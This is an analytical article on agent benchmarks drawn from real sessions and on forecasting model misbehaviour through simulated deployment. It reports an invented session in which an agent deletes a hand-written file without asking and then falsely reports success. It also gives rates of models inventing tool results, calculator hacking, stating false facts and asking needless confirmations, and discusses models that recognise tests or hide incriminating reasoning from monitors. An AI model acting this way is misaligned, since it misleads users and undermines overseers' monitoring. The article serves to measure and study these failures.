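CropChat draws on a public collection called SWE-chat. SWE-chat's logging tool saves a checkpoint whenever a programmer commits code, which means adding a set of changes to the project's history. Each checkpoint lists every agent session open at the time, including those unrelated to the code. SessionFarmer first groups neighbouring checkpoints that are no more than 24 hours apart and share a session. A language model then compares each session with the code changes, and SessionFarmer keeps the session only if it is judged to have contributed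 in all three votes.

The model next divides each group into episodes, each with a single goal. It does this twice, and SessionFarmer keeps an episode only if its start and end are the same both times. The two attempts matched on 356 episodes, while another 159 appeared in only one attempt. After further checks, 242 became tasks.

An agent reads everything said in an episode and writes one complete instruction. In one case, the programmer first asked the assistant to think harder about a website's page of posts. The assistant suggested several improvements, and the programmer replied, "fix them all." The finished task has six precise requirements, none of which were in the programmer's first message. One of them specifies where the row of page numbers should show gaps.

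Lu and colleagues tested how much context the writing agent needs by giving it different parts of the record and checking its instructions against a separate list of requirements. For the 34 tasks that span several sessions, the instructions fully covered 26% of the requirements when the agent was given only the first message, 54% with the first session and 75% with the whole record. For 20 tasks from a single session, coverage rose from 49% with the first message to 78% with the whole session. Joining sessions helps with only 14% of CropChat's tasks, but reading past the first message helps with most of them. Across the two benchmarks, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the user said after the first message.

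Lu and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. The best combination, Kimi K3 in the Codex harness, solved 39.3% of CropChat's tasks on a single attempt, and the worst, GLM-5.2 in the Pi harness, solved 21.1%. Switching Kimi K3 from Codex to Pi lowered its score to 30.9%. About a quarter of the tasks went unsolved in all 36 attempts. Lu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that they used to check solutions, so these scores don't show what the best models could do in November 2026.

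Four engineers also reviewed a sample of 28 CropEnterprise tasks made from their own team's work. They accepted the start and end of the episode in 94.6% of reviews, and accepted the instruction in every review that reached it. They did not review the tests.

### Which sessions survive

All four projects discard nearly everything they start with.

| Benchmark | Starting material | Final tasks | Whose work |
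|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | Developers at Meta |
| RealClawBench | 110,170 sessions | 281 | Employees of one organisation |
| SWE-Together | 11,260 sessions | 109 | Contributors to four public collections |
| CropChat | 5,851 sessions | 242 | Programmers who installed a logging tool |

These filters favour work that is clear and easy to check, so the tasks they keep may be less representative than a random sample of the same size. Suppose 60% of requests are clear and 40% are vague, and an agent succeeds with 70% of the clear ones and 30% of the vague ones. Its overall success rate is 54%. If the filters keep one in ten clear requests but only one in a hundred vague ones, 94% of the tasks will be clear, and the agent will score 67.5%. A comparison of task types, like the one for RealClawBench, wouldn't detect this bias if vague requests were equally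 common in every type.

Successful sessions are also more likely to be selected. REAP requires a change that developers merged, so it leaves out sessions in which the agent failed and the developer gave up. SWE-Together leaves out sessions in which the person wrote most of the final code. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), SWE-chat already leans towards successful outcomes, because programmers have to install its logging tool and commit the checkpoints. SWE-chat supplied all of CropChat and 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks. *AgentLogs* is a broader source, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public software projects, but it covers only agents that run on GitHub's cloud platform.

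Some filters work in the opposite direction. SessionFarmer drops changes of 100 lines or fewer, which probably removes many easy tasks. It also removed 34 tasks because an LLM judge found fault with the original programmers' code. The scores could therefore be higher or lower than the agents' success rate in ordinary use, and none of the four projects measured the difference.

Some kinds of work are missing almost entirely. In the longer JetBrains sessions, bug fixes and new features made up 45% of users' messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change or review someone's work, and it is unclear how a program could verify a plan or a review. Harvest has a more even mix than SWE-Bench Pro, with no type of work making up more than a quarter of its tasks, but it leaves out explanations and visual changes. It also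 loses many requests to delete unused code, because deleting it rarely makes a failing test pass.

A benchmark that represents one group of users well may not represent another. Slinko and colleagues sorted the messages in three public collections the same way they had sorted their own and found a different mix in each. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone and that benchmark makers should name the users they have in mind. Even a public collection can be narrow. For example, two software projects supply 77 of CropChat's 242 tasks.

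### Passing the tests and meeting the request

A typical Harvest task has just one fail-to-pass test, so an agent could pass it with a narrow repair that ignores the rest of the request. Meta considers this unlikely because the test depends on the changed code, but it describes passing as necessary but not sufficient.

Checks can also reject good work. In one RealClawBench task, the agent has to stop an error message from revealing users' access codes, and 26 of 44 recorded attempts failed. Some of the agents that failed had fixed the leak but left out a confirmation message that the verifier required, while others had damaged the program and still reported success.

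CropChat has the best evidence on how often such errors happen. Programmers had changed no test files in 57.9% of the original solutions, so SessionFarmer writes its own tests. It then runs them on versions of the solution that were deliberately broken to violate one requirement each. For example, one task involves a list of internet addresses allowed to use a server. A broken version let everyone in if the list contained only ranges of addresses, and the first set of tests didn't catch this. SessionFarmer also has an agent attempt the task without seeing the original solution. If the test results contradict the test-writing agent's own judgment of whether this attempt is correct, that agent revises the tests.

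Lu and colleagues measured the effect on 30 tasks whose tests had changed in this process, using GPT-6 Astra to judge which solutions were correct. Among solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra, the original tests rejected 68% of the correct ones and the revised tests rejected 34%. But the revised tests also accepted 24% of the incorrect solutions, up from 8%. For GPT-5.5, the revised tests still rejected 49% of the correct solutions. These 30 tasks may be worse than the rest, since all needed revision, and GPT-6 Astra can be wrong too. Even so, CropChat's low scores probably reflect some correct solutions that were marked as failures.

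Lu and colleagues also use an LLM judge to check code quality, looking for problems that a human reviewer might object to. Of the attempts that had passed the tests, the judge rejected only 2.1% on CropChat but 12.6% (13 of 103) on CropEnterprise. Some of its objections are minor. It rejected one CropChat solution for putting closing brackets on a new line, contrary to the project's settings, which a formatting program could have corrected.

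SWE-Together's LLM judge has a different weakness. When Wu and colleagues gave it the original solutions for the 93 tasks that had one, it passed only 78% of them. About a third of the unmet goals concerned how the agent should work, such as finding the cause of a fault before editing anything, which can't be judged from the finished code. Others reflected real flaws in the original work. The best agent's 63% should therefore be compared with about 78%, not 100%.

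An LLM judge also needs more than the agent's final answer. On RealClawBench, a judge given only the answer agreed with people's verdicts in 32% of cases. Adding the verifier's results and a record of the agent's actions raised agreement to 82%. Lv and colleagues use only the verifiers for their published scores, and the comparison doesn't show how often the verifiers are wrong.

### The user's exact words or a rewritten request

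Users write much shorter prompts for agents than benchmark makers do. The first message in a JetBrains session averages 31 words, while a CropChat instruction averages 374. Harvest keeps the developer's exact prompt, including company jargon and unexplained references. CursorBench, an internal benchmark at the coding company Cursor, also uses real requests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a CursorBench request that consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix".

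Using a developer's exact prompt tests whether an agent can work out what the developer means, which is a large part of the job. But it can also make the scoring unfair. If the developer settled an important detail in a meeting, the agent can fail a test because of information it had no access to. Meta reduces this risk by using only changes that each came from a single conversation, but this also excludes many tasks that people explain gradually.

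A complete instruction makes the tests fairer, because it gives the agent the information it needs to pass them. But the model that writes the instruction has already done part of the agent's task by working out what the user wanted. That model can also leave out requirements, as SessionFarmer's 75% coverage shows. Because the tests are based on the written instruction, an agent isn't penalized for ignoring those requirements.

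Rewriting can also make a benchmark look more realistic than it is. Lv and colleagues counted how many of eight features each instruction contained, such as a named file, a required format or a clear stopping point. Instructions in RealClawBench averaged 6.4 features and those in SWE-bench 3.9, which they treat as a sign that RealClawBench is closer to what users want. But they counted features in the rewritten instructions, and rewriting a vague request often adds these details.

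The best evidence on how much the wording matters comes from tasks that were not taken from recorded sessions. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents did on 75 tasks from existing benchmarks when they got the full instruction and when a simulated user began with a vague request and revealed the details as the work went on. The final tests were the same, but Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 50.7% with the full instruction to 26.7% with the simulated user, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Some of this drop occurred because the simulated user sometimes never mentioned a necessary requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, so the gap between the models looked much larger with complete instructions.

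Slinko and colleagues split the instructions for 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into up to three messages without removing any requirements. The cost roughly doubled, but the four models' success rates showed no consistent change. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly relied on one or a few runs, but together they suggest that agents have more trouble discovering what a user wants than following instructions that arrive in stages.

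A company that wants to choose an assistant for its own programmers therefore has good reason to keep their exact prompts, even if some of the failures are unfair. Complete instructions are better for comparing how well models write code once they know what to write. SWE-Together falls in between, because it starts with the user's own first message and lets a simulated user supply the rest. Its scores therefore depend partly on how well a language model plays that user.

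## How can a model be tested from the middle of a recorded session?

In a continuation test, a new model reads the prefix, which is the session's record up to a chosen point, and writes the next turn in the old model's place. Judges then score that turn. The test needs only the record, not the session's files or tools, so it also works for sessions that used a company's private tools or a customer's account. However, it doesn't show what the new turn would have led to.

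Two systems from 2026 use this method for different purposes. Min and colleagues' TraceDance looks for moments when an agent behaved badly, while OpenAI's Deployment Simulation samples ordinary conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release.

### Where to cut the record

In the invented session below, a user has told a coding agent that a sales page shows old figures.

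| Step | What the agent did | What it received back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the page's code | The page reads its figures from a folder called "saved" |
| 2 | Listed the folder | Two files: figures.csv and corrections_by_hand.csv |
| 3 | Wrote "I'll clear the folder so the figures refresh" and deleted both files | Done |
| 4 | Ran the page's update program | Error: corrections_by_hand.csv is missing |
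| 5 | Ran the same program again | The same error |
| 6 | Told the user that the page is now up to date | Nothing |

At step 3 the agent, without asking, deleted a file that somebody had apparently written by hand. To test another model on that decision, the cut has to fall between the result of step 2 and the first word of step 3. A cut after step 1 is too early, because the new model wouldn't know about the handwritten file. A cut in the middle of step 3, after the sentence about clearing the folder, is too late, because the new model may simply carry out the decision the old agent has already announced. Including the error from step 4 in the prefix would reveal the answer.

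The old model's private reasoning could also influence the new model, so Min and colleagues remove it. They keep the rest of the prefix, including the system instructions, tool definitions and results of earlier actions.

The same session contains two more moments worth testing. After the first error, the agent should work out what went wrong instead of running the program again. After the second, it should tell the user the truth. TraceDance has a rule for cutting the session at each kind of moment. An action cut comes just before the bad action. A failure cut keeps the error but removes the agent's response to it, and a claim cut keeps the work and its results but removes the agent's report. After a failure cut or a claim cut, the new model has to deal with a deletion that it didn't make.

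### Searching for past mistakes

A TraceDance user describes a bad behaviour in ordinary words, such as "repeating a failed command unchanged". Having a language model read every session would cost too much, so TraceDance first runs a small search program, called an anchor. For repeated commands, an anchor could look for two identical tool calls with an error between them. A cheap language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then reads a condensed version of each match and checks whether the behaviour occurred. On average, a successful request involved 128,297 session scans, 706 matches for the model to read and 40 finished items.

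Min and colleagues compared this procedure with two simpler ones on three behaviours. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the procedure found an average of 57 sessions that contained the behaviour. A keyword search followed by the same confirmation found 37, and having the cheap model read sessions directly found 17. The budget did not cover writing the anchors.

Anchors miss some cases. For two of the three behaviours, they found only 42 of the 67 and 31 of the 41 cases that the cheap model had found by reading. One of these behaviours was telling the user that all is well when a problem remains. Its anchor looked for a recent tool error, so it missed some cases in which the user had reported the problem. The resulting benchmarks therefore over-represent mistakes that leave a clear mark in the log.

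An anchor can also select the wrong sessions if it depends on what happened later. One request concerned agents that start using a new software library without adding it to the project's list of required libraries. The first anchor required the agent to edit that list later, so it excluded agents that never fixed the omission. A corrected version depended only on the situation when the agent first used the library, and it matched 32 sessions instead of 3.

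The system has a catalogue of behaviours with ready-made anchors, and it writes new anchors for other requests. Min and colleagues set aside 20,000 of their 252,557 sessions to develop the catalogue. They tested the system on 107 requests that it should have been able to fulfil, and it fulfilled 102. This produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 items. The system also rejected all 32 requests that it should have, such as those for behaviours that the traces couldn't show.

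### Scoring the next turn

Each behaviour has a rubric instead of a model answer. The rubric describes what a response must do to earn each score from 0 to 5. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) use it to score each response, which passes if the average of their scores is at least 4.

One item comes from a scheduled job in which an agent had to check the prices of three shares. It tried to install a Python library and got an error message that listed several solutions, including a virtual environment (a separate folder for a project's libraries). The original agent only added an option to the command and got the same error. When Kimi K3 continued from the first error, it created a virtual environment, installed the library there and scored 4.33. Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the libraries were already available. It scored 2.00 and failed the item, because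 the rubric gives low marks for delaying a solution that the error message has already supplied. The check did no harm, and Opus 4.8 might have created the environment on its next turn.

In September 2026, nine models had a mean pass rate of 26.7%, ranging from 22.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most failed responses, like the Opus 4.8 example, avoided the original mistake but fell short of the rubric. On average, these made up 57.0% of a model's failures, while 38.1% repeated the mistake and the rest were unclear. As a share of all responses, about 42% avoided the mistake but still failed, and about 28% repeated it.

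The pass rate also depends heavily on what the rubric requires and on where the pass mark is set.

| What the next turn had to do | Pass rate with a mark of 4 | Pass rate with a mark of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a valid tool call | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Respond well to an error, feedback or a user's limits | 33.5% | 62.2% |
| Claim only what the evidence supports | 28.9% | 55.1% |
| Make a necessary check before going on | 8.1% | 26.8% |

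The order is the same at both pass marks, so the finding that models are worst at checking first is more reliable than the figure of 8.1%. A model that is weak overall can also have particular strengths. Kimi K3 was one of the weaker models, but it passed 57.8% of the items about following the instructions in an error message, compared with 27.8% for Opus 4.8.

Scoring a single turn puts models that plan first at a disadvantage. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same items. In 91% of the to-do responses, the model only planned during that turn. It might have made the required check in the next turn, but nobody ran that turn.

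### How far to trust the items and the judges

Min and colleagues had two people review each of 100 items. Both reviewers confirmed that the original agent had shown the requested behaviour in 84. They disagreed about 11, both rejected 4, and both said they lacked the information to judge the last one.

The reviewers also scored one model's response to each of those 84 items. The LLM judges agreed with people's pass or fail verdicts 81.0% of the time, as often as the two people agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that the judges are accurate, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses. A judge that failed every response without reading it would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

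A fairer measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

People passed 16.7% of the responses and the judges passed 22.6%, so chance agreement would be 0.167 × 0.226 + 0.833 × 0.774 = 0.683. Kappa between the judges and people is (0.810 − 0.683) / (1 − 0.683) = 0.40, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the two people was 0.31. The judges agree with people about as well as the two people agree with each other, but neither kappa is high. People passed only 44.7% of the responses that the judges passed.

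Individual verdicts are therefore weak evidence, but averages over thousands of responses can still be useful if the errors affect all models similarly. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, were also being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own responses over other models' by about 0.22 points out of 5, while Opus 4.8 showed no clear bias. Removing either judge did not change the rank of either model.

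### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

A developer about to release a model also needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method for estimating this. They sample evenly from recent ChatGPT conversations, without looking for bad ones. They cut each conversation at a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If it finds that the model falsely claims to be working in the background in 12 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast is that same rate. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

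The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of how people use the models.

The table gives some of GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

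| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of invented tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and also wrong about the direction of change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases.

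Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These covered only disallowed content, such as hate or harassment. Over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation predicted it correctly in all four cases and the challenging prompts in two.

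The advantage is probably real, but 13 is a small number and some of the rates are very low. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 replies, or one or two replies in a sample of 200,000. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts also concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change.

The other method uses the last model's rates of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new one. Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than this, but overall it didn't. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Their scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few of these decided the result. The simulation scored worse than the other method on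 false facts by more than its overall deficit, and better on invented tool results by almost as much.

This was also only partly an advance forecast. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, more than a month after the release but a day before they looked at the results. Later they corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. They therefore don't treat its narrow advantage over the rates estimated from challenging prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

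### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't run the model the way ChatGPT does. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also having it continue conversations that people had held with it.

Suppose that, per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 8 simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, 10 simulated replies to its own conversations, and 40 real replies. The first two rates differ only in whose conversations were used, so the conversations account for a factor of 1.25. The last two come from the same kind of conversation, but only one is simulated, so the simulation accounts for a factor of 4. Together, these errors make the first rate 5 times too low. If one error had raised the rate and the other had lowered it, they would have partly cancelled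 out.

In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Without the simulation error, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the new model in this study was similar to the old one, and a release with a major new tool might lead people to use the model for quite different things.

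The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated review of simulated replies would have found it before the release. The team ran that review after the release, and calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in this period. One fairly common example gives little evidence of how many rarer ones the review would miss.

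### Simulating the tools

A chat reply often needs no tools, but a coding agent may use them hundreds of times before it finishes. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools in a test based on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The unreleased model wrote the whole final turn, including its tool calls, and GPT-5.4 supplied the results.

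To keep the results realistic, GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. If the new model ran the same command as the old one, GPT-5.4 could return the same result. If the command needed only the code, GPT-5.4 could run it on the copy.

A second program, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared a real and a simulated ending of each session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. However, the program shared its underlying model with the simulator, so it may have overlooked the simulator's mistakes. An invented test result can also be plausible but wrong, so this comparison doesn't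 establish that the simulated endings were correct.

Having GPT-5.4 continue its own sessions gives more useful evidence. OpenAI reports that the model's rates of misbehaviour with simulated tools were just about within the margin of error of its real rates. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not publish GPT-5.5's actual rates.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the system that raised the flags read this reasoning, as the graders in the ChatGPT study did for behaviours such as deception, some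 of the drop could be due to the system missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own behaviour and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. Traditional tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

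Simulated conversations closely match real ones partly because everything in them except the last reply is real. The model's reasoning provides a separate check. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. On tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, it did so in 62% to 76% of runs.

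Tests that invent the whole situation are harder to make realistic. In the testing tool Petri, one model makes up a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for the model being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models a Petri transcript beside a real one. The models ranked the Petri transcript as more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs. When the tested model helped revise each step of the scenario, the figure rose to between 6% and 26%, still far below the 50% expected if the models couldn't tell the transcripts apart. The revised scenarios also strayed further from the behaviour they were supposed to test.

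Realistic tools only partly prevent models from recognising tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took ordinary coding tasks from their own work at the UK's AI Security Institute and ran them in a simulated version of Claude Code. The best of the models they tested could tell these sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. In the same simulated environment, models recognised tests much more often when the task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. The task itself revealed that it was a test, and continuing a real session avoids this only for situations that have already arisen in real use.

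Continuing another model's session creates a different clue, because the tested model did not write the earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text in which the model appeared to favour the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of one type of insertion. Models also often returned to their usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign.

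The results for coding sessions were less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost every session as not its own, including most of its own successful ones, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to label a session as its own if the work had succeeded. The testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. A model may therefore respond to the formatting of a prefix as well as to its content.

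Min and colleagues did not measure whether any of this affected TraceDance's scores. Most of their sessions came from ByteDance's Doubao models, so most of the tested models had to continue another model's work. For Deployment Simulation, some indirect evidence suggests that the effect is limited. When GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, both the users' messages and the model that wrote the earlier replies changed. Together, these changes altered the rates by a factor of no more than about 2.5. However, both models came from OpenAI and may write similarly.

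### Using public conversations instead

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside researchers need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in real use.

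Estimates from WildChat roughly showed which misbehaviours were common and which were rare. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In Williams and colleagues' narrower comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

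Estimates for the six misbehaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as estimates for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contain at most two user messages, and they rarely involve long tasks with tools. One exception was calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 showed on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although nobody could have seen that behaviour in 2023.

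Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader worked without it, the average error for the categories of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for judging whether a model had hidden its uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. Petri is meant to provoke rare and serious misbehaviour, while WildChat contains mostly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest either that everyday behaviour predicts serious misbehaviour or that Petri's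 overall score depends largely on ordinary faults such as unsupported claims, but they don't know which. Their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, and the data are old enough that some models may have trained on them.

### Finding weaknesses and estimating frequency

TraceDance and Deployment Simulation both have a model write the next turn of a real session, but they choose the sessions in opposite ways.

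| | TraceDance | Deployment Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions used | Those in which an agent showed a particular fault | An even sample of recent conversations |
| What the score measures | How well a model handles moments where another agent went wrong | How often a model misbehaves in that kind of use |
| Typical result | 26.7% of responses pass | 12 false claims per 100,000 replies |
| What it misses | New mistakes in sessions that the old agent handled well | Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample |

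A TraceDance score can't be read as a frequency. Suppose an old agent deletes files without asking in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and a new model makes the same mistake in only 30 of those 100. On a benchmark built from the 100 sessions, this looks like a large improvement. But the new model might also delete files without asking in 200 of the 99,900 sessions that the old agent handled properly, none of which are in the benchmark. It would then make the mistake 230 times in all, more than twice as often as the old agent.

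Chance makes the new model look better too. If the old agent deletes files half the time in situations like these, it would repeat the mistake in about 50 of its own 100 sessions on a second attempt. A new model with the same failure rate could seem to have halved the problem. Comparing several new models on the same items avoids this, as long as the way the items were selected doesn't put one of them at a disadvantage. Min and colleagues checked whether a newer Doubao model did especially badly on items taken from older Doubao models' mistakes, and found no clear sign that it did.

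Failure rates on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from past failures, can differ greatly from those in real use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response to 21.0% of the harassment prompts but produced such content in 0.063% of real replies, a more than 300-fold difference. On extremism, its failure rate on the prompts stayed at zero while the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average use.

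An even sample has the opposite problem, because it may include too few examples of a rare fault. At a rate of 4.6 cases per 100,000, simulating 100,000 conversations should produce about five examples of extremist content, too few to work out what triggers it. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A search like TraceDance's can collect dozens of examples of a rare fault, as long as some agent has already shown it.

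Williams and colleagues suggest partly getting around this limit by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If evaluators include conversations about weapons at 50 times the normal rate, they can count each failure in them as one-fiftieth of a case and still get an unbiased estimate. This works only if they know how likely each conversation was to be chosen and every kind of conversation had some chance of being chosen. Evaluators can't correct TraceDance's items this way, because TraceDance excluded all sessions in which the old agent behaved well.

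## How well do trace-generated tests resist memorisation and overfitting?

A new trace protects very well against memorised answers. If an agent first picked up a key at step 4 of a game it played this morning, no model can have learned that in training. But a model can still benefit from knowing the game, which may be decades old, or the question templates, scoring rules and usual answers, which may all be public.

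Li and colleagues acknowledge that EMemBench's design reduces contamination but does not eliminate it, because the program that produces the questions stays the same. Models may learn its templates or train on similar material.

### Answering without the trace

EMemBench has a question template for the survival game Crafter about whether one event happened before another. Suppose the question is "Did you collect stone before you collected wood?" A player needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, and needs wood to make the pickaxe, so the answer is "no" for every run in which both events happened. A model that knows the rules can answer correctly without remembering its run. It may not even need to know the rules in advance, because EMemBench's software can add them to the prompt that contains the questions, and they include an instruction to start by gathering wood.

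Consider a run with six events, which form 15 pairs: collecting wood, placing a table, making a wooden pickaxe, collecting stone, drinking and sleeping. The rules determine the order of the first four events, and so of six pairs. A model that knows the rules and guesses the order of the other nine pairs should get 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 right, or 70%. If the same model scored 79% with its trace, the trace would have supplied only (79 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 30% of the possible improvement.

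The effect on EMemBench's overall score is much smaller, because at most two of about 80 questions come from this template. But other templates are also open to guessing. Six of the 39 templates for text games have yes-or-no answers. If every template supplied the same number of questions, guessing at random on those six would earn about 8% of the points for answerable questions.

Asking the same model the same questions with and without the trace would show how much its score depends on the trace. For this comparison, the prompt should require a best guess, because EMemBench tells models to reply "not answerable" when they lack information. Without the trace, a model that followed this instruction would decline every question, and its score would not show what it could have guessed.

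Li and colleagues do not report this control for any model. Their test of people answering from memory cannot replace it, because those people had just played the game. The unanswerable questions can expose some guessing, since they concern plausible things that never happened. A model that relies on what usually happens in such games may claim to have found a sword it never saw. But a model can avoid that mistake and still answer the stone question from the rules alone.

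### Old games and published worlds

EMemBench's text games include Zork and Colossal Cave Adventure, for which players have been publishing walkthroughs for decades. A model can learn a game's map from a walkthrough, but not when an agent entered the kitchen in a particular run. One template produces questions about whether one place is reachable from another within a certain number of steps. A model that has learned the map could answer these without playing.

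The published scores for each game allow a rough check of whether models do better on famous games. GPT-5.1 averaged 44.2% on Colossal Cave and the three Zork games, and 44.1% on the other eleven. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 39.3% and 35.7%, but its scores vary so much between games that this gap could easily be chance. Neither model seems to have had a large advantage on the famous games, though harder questions on those games could hide one.

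Training on the test worlds is another way to overfit. Crafter generates each world from a number called a seed, and Li and colleagues published the five seeds they used so that others could repeat their tests. A developer could recreate those five worlds and train a model on hundreds of runs in them. The test would still require the model to recall what it did in its own run, but it might already have memorised where the nearest coal is. Using a new seed for every test would prevent this, but later models would then be tested in different worlds from earlier ones.

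Li and colleagues have also released the traces and questions for the version of the test in which every model gets the same history. GPT-4.1 produced these traces by playing each text game once. The release contains roughly 1,200 questions, about 80 per game, and they can leak like those of any other fixed question set.

### Solutions within the agent's reach

An answer can also leak during the test. Meta removes Harvest prompts that give the number of the finished change, because a model could use it to look up the answer, and Meta can't block the tools for looking up past changes without disrupting normal work.

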